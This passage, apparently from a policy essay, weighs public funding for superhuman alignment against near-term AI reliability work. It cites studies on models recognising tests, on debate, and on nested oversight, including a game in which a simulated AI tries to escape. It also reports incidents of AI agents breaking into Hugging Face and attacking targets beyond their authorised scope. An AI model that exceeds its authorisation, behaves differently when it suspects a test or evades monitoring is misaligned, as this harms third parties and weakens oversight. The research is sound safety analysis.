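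The resulting score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of nine models by Needham and colleagues, in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks that AI agents carried out. The two studies used different records, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

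Li and colleagues treat their scores as upper limits on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the models answered honestly. Counting how often models mention tests in their own reasoning gives something closer to a lower limit, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could still often recognise them.

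Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1 percent between the two settings, and a 2026 study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. This is reassuring about current models, so most of today's test results are probably not worthless. It is less reassuring about deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model by definition acts differently when it recognises a test.

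Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety testing before release has become harder because models can more often tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised them.

### Can better testing fix this?

The obvious fix is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had Astra regenerate the last step with simulated tools. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

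Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, but when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. These results are much better evidence than another 50,000 artificial tests would have been, because the tasks are more like real use. This approach works for coding because OpenAI has plenty of real coding tasks to copy, but nobody has records of a superhuman system at work.

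Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed the wrong part of reliability engineering. They attribute the safety of aerospace systems to engineers' careful decisions throughout development, rather than to planes not crashing in tests. By contrast, the safety arguments that alignment researchers have proposed for AI models mostly rely on nobody having found a problem just before release.

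They would start much earlier, by listing what could go wrong and choosing training methods that make it less likely. For deceptive alignment, one of their worked examples, a developer would have to consider whether its training rewards deception, and change the training if so, before anyone tested the finished model.

This may be the best example of reliability research carrying over, and it doesn't require anybody to fool the model. All three researchers work at a centre in York that belongs to UK Research and Innovation, so the British state supports this work too. But aerospace engineers know which designs make engines fail because they have taken apart many failed engines. AI developers don't yet know which kinds of training produce a deceptive model, so they would have little to base careful decisions on.

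### Do safety benchmarks mostly measure capability?

Reliability research may also be measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could pass off an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. If they are right, a government that paid for higher scores on those benchmarks would be funding improvements that companies were going to make anyway.

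A correlation doesn't prove that safety improved as a by-product of capability, though. Companies that spend more on capability may also spend more on safety, and OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to attack to new training methods designed for that purpose.

More recent results also suggest that some kinds of safety get worse as models improve. Astra is more capable than Sol, resists attackers better and scores better on OpenAI's alignment tests. But it is harder to monitor because its reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour, and newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Work on those problems can't be dismissed as safetywashing, because greater capability lowers the scores.

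Before funding a benchmark, a government could check whether its scores rise or fall as models improve. If they rise on their own, companies will probably do the work without public money. The case for public funding is stronger if they fall.

### What if nobody knows the right answer?

Everything described so far depends on someone being able to specify the right behaviour and recognise it afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems did alignment research themselves, but they worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits could measure. The paper warns that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

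Irving has spent years on debate, a method meant for cases where the judge doesn't know the answer. Carro and colleagues tested it with 507 people. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about their subject. The judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

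Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single AI system argue for an answer and take questions made no significant difference. In weighted votes by groups of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

This is real progress, but on questions whose answers experts already know, judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

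Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker AI models did the judging. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. Results with AI judges matter because people don't have time to judge everything AI systems produce, so most large-scale oversight would need AI judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.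 A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

The judge in that experiment could check a criticism by working through an example. But a judge who can't follow step 40 of the research agent's proof can only trust or ignore a critic who says that step is wrong. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their result extends to work that nobody can check by computer.

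Debate may not be the best method either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having the models resolve their disagreement together beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weaker AI judges.

### What happens as the gap grows?

The studies above compare a particular judge with a particular system. Engels and colleagues instead estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system gets further ahead. They rated the models the way chess federations rate players. If the Guard has a rating of G at some game and Houdini has a rating of H, the Guard wins with probability:

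1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

When Houdini is rated 400 points above the Guard, the Guard has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. Engels and colleagues also rated each model's general ability and measured how skill at each game rises with that rating.

A person or a trusted weak model might still supervise a much stronger model in stages, by supervising a slightly stronger model, which supervises one that is stronger again, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini 10 times in 11, and the system to be supervised is 800 points more able than the first Guard.

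Supervising it directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two stages, the Guard wins each one 50 percent of the time and both 25 percent of the time. With four stages, it wins each one 76 percent of the time and all four 33 percent of the time. A fifth stage slightly lowers the overall success rate, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap at each stage. Adding stages therefore helps a lot, but oversight still fails about two times in three, even though the game favours the overseer.

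For the games they tested, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates when the system is 400 points more able than the first Guard, using the best number of stages:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find the flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
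| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate, but its 51.7 percent is little better than the 50 percent a judge would get by picking at random. All four rates fall further as the system gets stronger.

These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the models date from early 2025 and played adversaries on the researchers' instructions. More hopefully, in three of the four games the Guards' skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdinis' did, so better models might make oversight easier if people can trust them. The exception was backdoor code, which is unfortunately the closest of the four to what armed forces worry about.

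Training a strong model on a weak model's judgements has a similar problem. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) finds that the strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the questions the weak model can't judge. Its average accuracy can look fine because the weak model couldn't detect those mistakes.

The NSF partly funded Engels and colleagues' work, through a physics institute and a student fellowship. Some American public money therefore supports research on superhuman alignment but would not appear in a list of safety programmes.

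### Are these problems still in the future?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and testing to fix weaknesses the attack had revealed.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. But Astra often reasoned about how the task would be graded, and in particular about whether somebody had made it impossible on purpose. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

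AISI tested Astra on a related problem and got a very different result. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, including software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. When AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

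AISI also found that Astra often thought about what the task allowed and then went beyond it anyway. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising that they were automated. Astra looks safe in OpenAI's test and much less safe in AISI's, so a government that had paid for only one of them could easily have misjudged the model.

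AISI is cautious about its result because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real setting. But AISI also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their instructions.

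These events are good evidence of a present risk to countries. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Such an agent could damage a hospital or a power grid without being superhuman at everything, so a government that cares only about its own citizens has strong reason to pay for containing it. AI Forge's second cycle already includes a call for ways to keep agents within authorised bounds.

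Some near-term reliability work would also help with superhuman systems. One clearer instruction cut Astra's out-of-scope attacks from 12 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. Monitoring helps too, and companies have their own reasons to pay for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20 percent increase in computing costs for its new safety monitoring, and that fifteen state attorneys general have ordered it to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face attack.

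The incidents are weaker evidence about superhuman systems. They make it harder to dismiss the idea that capable agents will pursue goals nobody gave them or treat a test as something to beat. However, people could tell that these agents had done wrong as soon as they saw what had happened. The break-in had an obvious victim and left evidence people could examine. A subtle hole in one of the research agent's proofs would have no victim, and nobody could read the evidence.

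The incidents could therefore increase funding for AI control without doing much for scalable oversight. A DARPA manager who wants to contain rogue agents can now answer "Who cares?" by naming a company that one of them attacked, but there is still no such example for a manager who wants to check proofs that nobody can follow.

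## Is superhuman alignment short of money once all funders are counted?

A government that ignores superhuman alignment does little harm if others fund the research, but in 2024 hardly anyone did. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects that year. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, gives far more today.

### What charities give

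Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The charity committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Those totals aren't comparable with Transformer's $12 million, because they also cover security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means getting more people into the field. Alignment and oversight come to about 7 percent of the total in 2024, the only year with both figures. The same share of $1 billion would be about $70 million.

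The real figure for 2026 is probably higher because of the $160 million grant to Resolution, which clearly counts as superhuman alignment. But the whole grant shouldn't be counted as one year's spending. If Resolution spread the unconditional $108 million over three years, it would spend $36 million a year.

Other large grants are harder to classify. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped develop AI control, is getting more than $70 million over two years, mostly for shared work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is getting an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Whether that counts as superhuman alignment depends on what the mathematicians decide to study.

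### What companies spend

Companies may well spend more than charities, but they don't publish the figures. Anthropic doesn't disclose its spending on safety research in its draft IPO prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But it has said that it used 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety in a sample week in July 2026.

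Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Applying the 6% figure to that amount gives a rough estimate of $356 million, or about $700 million over a full year.

The estimate could easily be too high or too low. It leaves out salaries, includes computing for internal uses other than research, and is based on one week in July that may not be typical. "Safety" presumably includes a lot of near-term reliability work, such as stopping people from using Claude to help build weapons. If superhuman alignment gets between a tenth and a half of the safety computing, that is $70 million to $350 million a year.

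A company's pledges are not a reliable guide to what it spends. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Jan Leike, who co-led that work, resigned the following year and warned that the company wasn't putting enough into controlling future systems (NDTV, *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*).

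Here is what those numbers imply for a year's spending on superhuman alignment. The assumptions are guesses, and the table leaves out smaller charities.

| Funder | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million (Resolution's unconditional money over three years) | $330 million (a third of 2026 commitments) |
| Anthropic | $70 million (a tenth of its safety computing) | $350 million (half of its safety computing) |
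| All other companies | Nothing | $350 million (as much as Anthropic) |
| Total | About $106 million | About $1 billion |

Governments add little to the funding for superhuman alignment. On generous assumptions, AI Forge and the Alignment Project together put in about $21 million, some of which came from companies and charities. Public universities also pay many researchers' salaries, but nobody seems to have added those up.

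So the world probably spends between $100 million and $1 billion a year. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spends on computing for training, research and internal use.

Whether that is too little depends on whose proposal you compare it with. Shulman and Thornley wanted the American government to spend up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade, or up to $1 billion a year. Coefficient now expects to commit about $1 billion a year on its own. Jones would spend more than 300 times that amount.

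Money may also have stopped being the main constraint. In 2025 Irving had about 100 very promising applications and was at least £13 million short. In 2026 Coefficient Giving writes that its main constraint is staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. But it expects to keep turning down good proposals, so some researchers with good ideas are presumably still short of money.

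### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, most of whom had published on those topics, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

The experts scored each topic from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a topic's "promise", which can be at most 25.

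| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | Shared work (arguable) |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | Near-term reliability |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | Shared work |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | Shared work |
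| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | Near-term reliability |

Superhuman alignment is not in the survey's top five. Three of the five closely match the EU tender's lots on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Judged against this survey, the EU's spending hardly looks tilted.

The survey is a weak baseline, though, because so few people rated each topic. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked topic. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have ranked third.

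The questions also put superhuman alignment at a disadvantage. A disaster that kills 200 people meets the importance threshold, so a topic scores no higher for preventing extinction. Research that needs ten years scores badly on a question about a two-year period.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed this problem and listed eight topics that the experts rated as very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some are about securing AI systems against theft and tampering. Others are about understanding models deeply, including "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows even if nobody can check the answer. That would be very useful for supervising the research agent whose proofs nobody can follow. O'Brien and colleagues think these topics probably need larger programmes lasting several years, which is an argument for patient funders.

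Another baseline comes from a meeting Singapore hosted in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Huawei, Tsinghua University, AISI and the EU's AI Office.

They call a few priorities critical after the past year. One is to find alignment, control and testing methods that work on AI systems that resist oversight. They also warn that developers now use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The other priorities are about misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and powerful models that anyone can download.

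This shows that superhuman alignment isn't a fringe concern, even among people who work for rival countries and companies. It can't show how much money the subject deserves, because the list doesn't weight its priorities. The list also isn't independent of the governments whose budgets it might be used to judge, since some of their officials helped write it.

Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For child safety, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. If they are right, some near-term reliability research has a low return even leaving superhuman systems aside, and a government could do more good by making companies use existing safeguards.

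### What researchers publish

Published research is a third baseline. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent would reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025.

Agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total grew from 34 to 1,282, mainly as researchers started attacking and restricting chatbots.

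Over the six years, there were 113 papers on scalable oversight and 37 on agent foundations. Together, these papers on superhuman alignment made up about 7 percent of safety papers. Interpretability alone had 761 papers, while scheming and deception had 14 and AI control had two.

If AI Forge's money were split evenly, superhuman alignment would get between 7 and 11 percent, not counting the challenge on autonomous research. AI Forge therefore isn't tilted away from superhuman alignment compared with what researchers publish. Silva also classes ordinary robustness and explainability research separately from safety. Including it would lower superhuman alignment's share of publications and make AI Forge's share look even larger by comparison.

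None of the eight older American defence programmes covered superhuman alignment, but eight is a small sample. Even if each had had a 7 percent chance of being about it, there would have been a better than even chance that none was. The omission is more striking when compared with DARPA's own list of threats.

Publication counts are an imperfect baseline for funding, because a paper may take one student a few months or a large team a year. Silva also left out workshops, preprints and companies' own reports, where a lot of alignment research appears. The counts also depend heavily on how safety is defined. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva's method classified only 27 percent that way.

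Publications show only what researchers do, which may not be what they should do. If universities neglect superhuman alignment too, a government that copies them will repeat the mistake. Silva thinks the field instead neglects the people whom AI already harms. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

### Should governments leave alignment to others?

It is easy to argue for dividing the work between governments and charities. An army has vehicles, testing grounds and soldiers, so it can test battlefield AI in a way no charity could. A charity can act quickly on an unusual idea. For example, Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after first talking to him.

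Suppose an army and a charity each have $100 million. The army could buy ten units of reliability or two of alignment, while the charity could buy one unit of reliability or four of alignment. If both split their money evenly, the world gets 5.5 units of reliability and three of alignment. If the army funds only reliability and the charity funds only alignment, the world gets ten and four. In this example, a government that tilts towards reliability helps the world get more of both, as long as the charity funds alignment.

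But the argument may be wrong about who should fund what. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, points out that companies already have reason to fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. If customers pay for that kind of reliability anyway, public money would do more good elsewhere. This doesn't apply to all near-term reliability work, since few customers need a drone that works in fog while under attack.

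A more obvious problem with relying on companies for alignment is their conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. It also says that new models bring in customers and revenue. If a company found that its alignment methods would fail on its next model, it would have a strong financial reason to hope the finding was wrong.

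Some evidence suggests that superhuman alignment isn't short of money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look normal to investors. If so, it may spend more on alignment than shareholders would like. But thezvi also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve itself, and a company that believes this can't wait long for an alignment result.

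Companies could also be spending a lot on the wrong methods. According to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work once models pass human intelligence. Irving now runs a portfolio of neglected research bets at Resolution, so he has an interest in saying this. Even so, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* concedes that no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe, which is partly why OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project.

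One charity now expects to commit more in a year than the NSF says it invests in AI of every kind, which is more than $700 million. This makes the objection that philanthropy is too small to fill the gap much weaker than it was in 2024, when it was a good one.

The better objection now is that superhuman alignment research depends so heavily on Coefficient, a charity that gets most of its money from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A typical Coefficient grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so the charity can act quickly. But if its staff have misjudged which research matters, few others have the money to fund what they overlooked. The Alignment Project had a similar weakness when it relied on a handful of specialists.

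Governments also have powers that charities lack. The European Commission can evaluate a company's model and ask for changes, but Coefficient has no such authority. A charity-funded researcher who needs to study the most capable models depends on the goodwill of companies that might not like the findings. This is a good reason for governments to secure access for researchers, but they could do so and still leave the grants to charities.

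States can also fund research for decades, as they have with particle physics. A state could fund alignment for longer than a charity, but so far none has tried. The NSF's safety programme ended after one call, ARIA redesigned Safeguarded AI partway through, and Britain's second round never opened. Coefficient and its predecessor have funded the field for longer than any of those programmes lasted.

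### Does public money attract researchers or divert them?

If there are too few researchers, a new reliability grant could reduce work on alignment by paying for somebody who would otherwise have worked on it. The grant could also bring in somebody new, who might later move on to harder problems.

Some evidence suggests that public money attracts people to the field. The Alignment Project drew hundreds of applications, some from economists and physicists. But applicants aren't necessarily new to the field, and some would have done the same work with charitable money.

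Safety research has also grown quickly without much public help. Silva found 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020. Over that period, the NSF's only dedicated safety programme had a planned budget of $20 million. Most of the growth must have had other causes, such as the arrival of chatbots that researchers could easily study.

Diversion is harder to detect because there is no record of the work researchers would otherwise have done. One possible test is to see what researchers on the Alignment Project's shortlist did after narrowly missing out on a grant. The grants mattered a lot if most of these researchers went back to economics or physics, but attracted fewer people than they seem to if most carried on with alignment. The same test would work for AI Forge, where it could also show whether people who won robustness grants had previously worked on alignment.

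The clearest known movement of researchers is out of government, with Irving and several of his colleagues leaving AISI to start Resolution. From the British government's perspective that is diversion, but the researchers are still working on superhuman alignment.

### What would correct a tilt?

The right correction depends on the cause. If each country neglects alignment because most of the benefit goes to foreigners, countries can pool their money. In the invented example, an alignment project that cut the risk by one in 10 million was worth $100 million to one country, which is only what it cost, while reliability work that cost the same was worth $300 million.

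If ten such countries split the cost, each would pay $10 million for a benefit of $100 million, a tenfold return, compared with threefold from reliability. But any country could still stay out and let the other nine pay. A simple remedy is to open the fund only when all ten have pledged, so that a country that refuses loses its $100 million benefit.

The Alignment Project pools money from several countries without that rule. It has funded 60 projects, but its partners couldn't keep it going when the host decided not to hold another round. Six months earlier, UK AISI had described those partners as "a growing coalition". A pooled fund with its own staff and several years' money would be less vulnerable if one government changed its plans.

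If programme managers instead neglect alignment because their bosses reward benchmark scores, the bosses can reserve a fixed share of the budget for alignment, regardless of scores. Twenty percent of AI Forge's budget would be $8 million. Gan cites a call by Bengio and others for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A reserved share might cost a company less than it fears. In Gan's main scenario, an AI company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. Capability research then speeds up with the square root of the computing power it gets. Doubling the safety share by taking five points from capability research would leave the speed of that research at:

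√(45 / 50) ≈ 0.95

The company would lose about 5 percent of its speed, and 18 months of progress would take about two and a half weeks longer. A company two weeks ahead of its closest rival might still refuse. These figures are assumptions from a scenario, not measurements of a real company.

Enforcing a reserved share for alignment is the harder part, because somebody has to read the projects. Gan writes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, but find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research. Government budgets have the same problem on a smaller scale. DARPA already uses "AI control" for keeping records of software components, so an official who had to spend 20 percent on alignment could probably meet the target by relabelling other work.

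Institutes independent of defence would help if military need caused the tilt. The evidence that it did is mixed, since the NSF's known safety grants and the EU's tender also lean towards near-term reliability, and Canada's civilian institute openly put known and emerging risks first. AISI did fund superhuman alignment, but it also hired people who wanted to fund it. An independent institute without such people, or without a mandate to work on distant problems, would probably do more testing.

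Kraprayoon's proposal, written for the Federation of American Scientists, mainly addresses a shortage of money and researchers. It calls for DARPA and the NSF to lead a consortium with companies and universities, in which companies would provide access to their models and get early use of the results. It also calls for a fellowship programme costing about $40 million a year, and suggests that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into security and assurance, which at the NSF would be $35 million to $70 million a year.

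Most of that money would go to near-term reliability and shared work. Kraprayoon's priorities are understanding unexpected abilities, protecting AI hardware from theft and sabotage, and preparing for large numbers of AI agents. They resemble the top items in the expert survey, unsurprisingly, since Kraprayoon helped write it. The plan would increase total funding but do little to reduce the tilt toward near-term reliability. The fellowship seems the most useful part for superhuman alignment, because it would train new researchers, some of whom might choose the subject.

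The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, worries that AI companies will soon automate their own research. Its report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and new DARPA and NSF programmes on verification. Verification here means checking what a data centre is doing, for example to see whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

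A better-funded CAISI could tell doubtful officials how close the danger is, and verification would make it safer for countries to slow down or share the work. Each would help with a possible cause of neglect, but none of the 23 recommendations creates a fund for alignment research.

One option is for the government to wait until automated research passes a set danger threshold, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. This could move far more money than any grant programme, and it would cost little if the danger never arrived. But it depends on researchers being able to use the money well at short notice. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. If alignment research takes years to pay off, as some of the topics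 in the expert survey seem to, waiting for the threshold could leave too little time.
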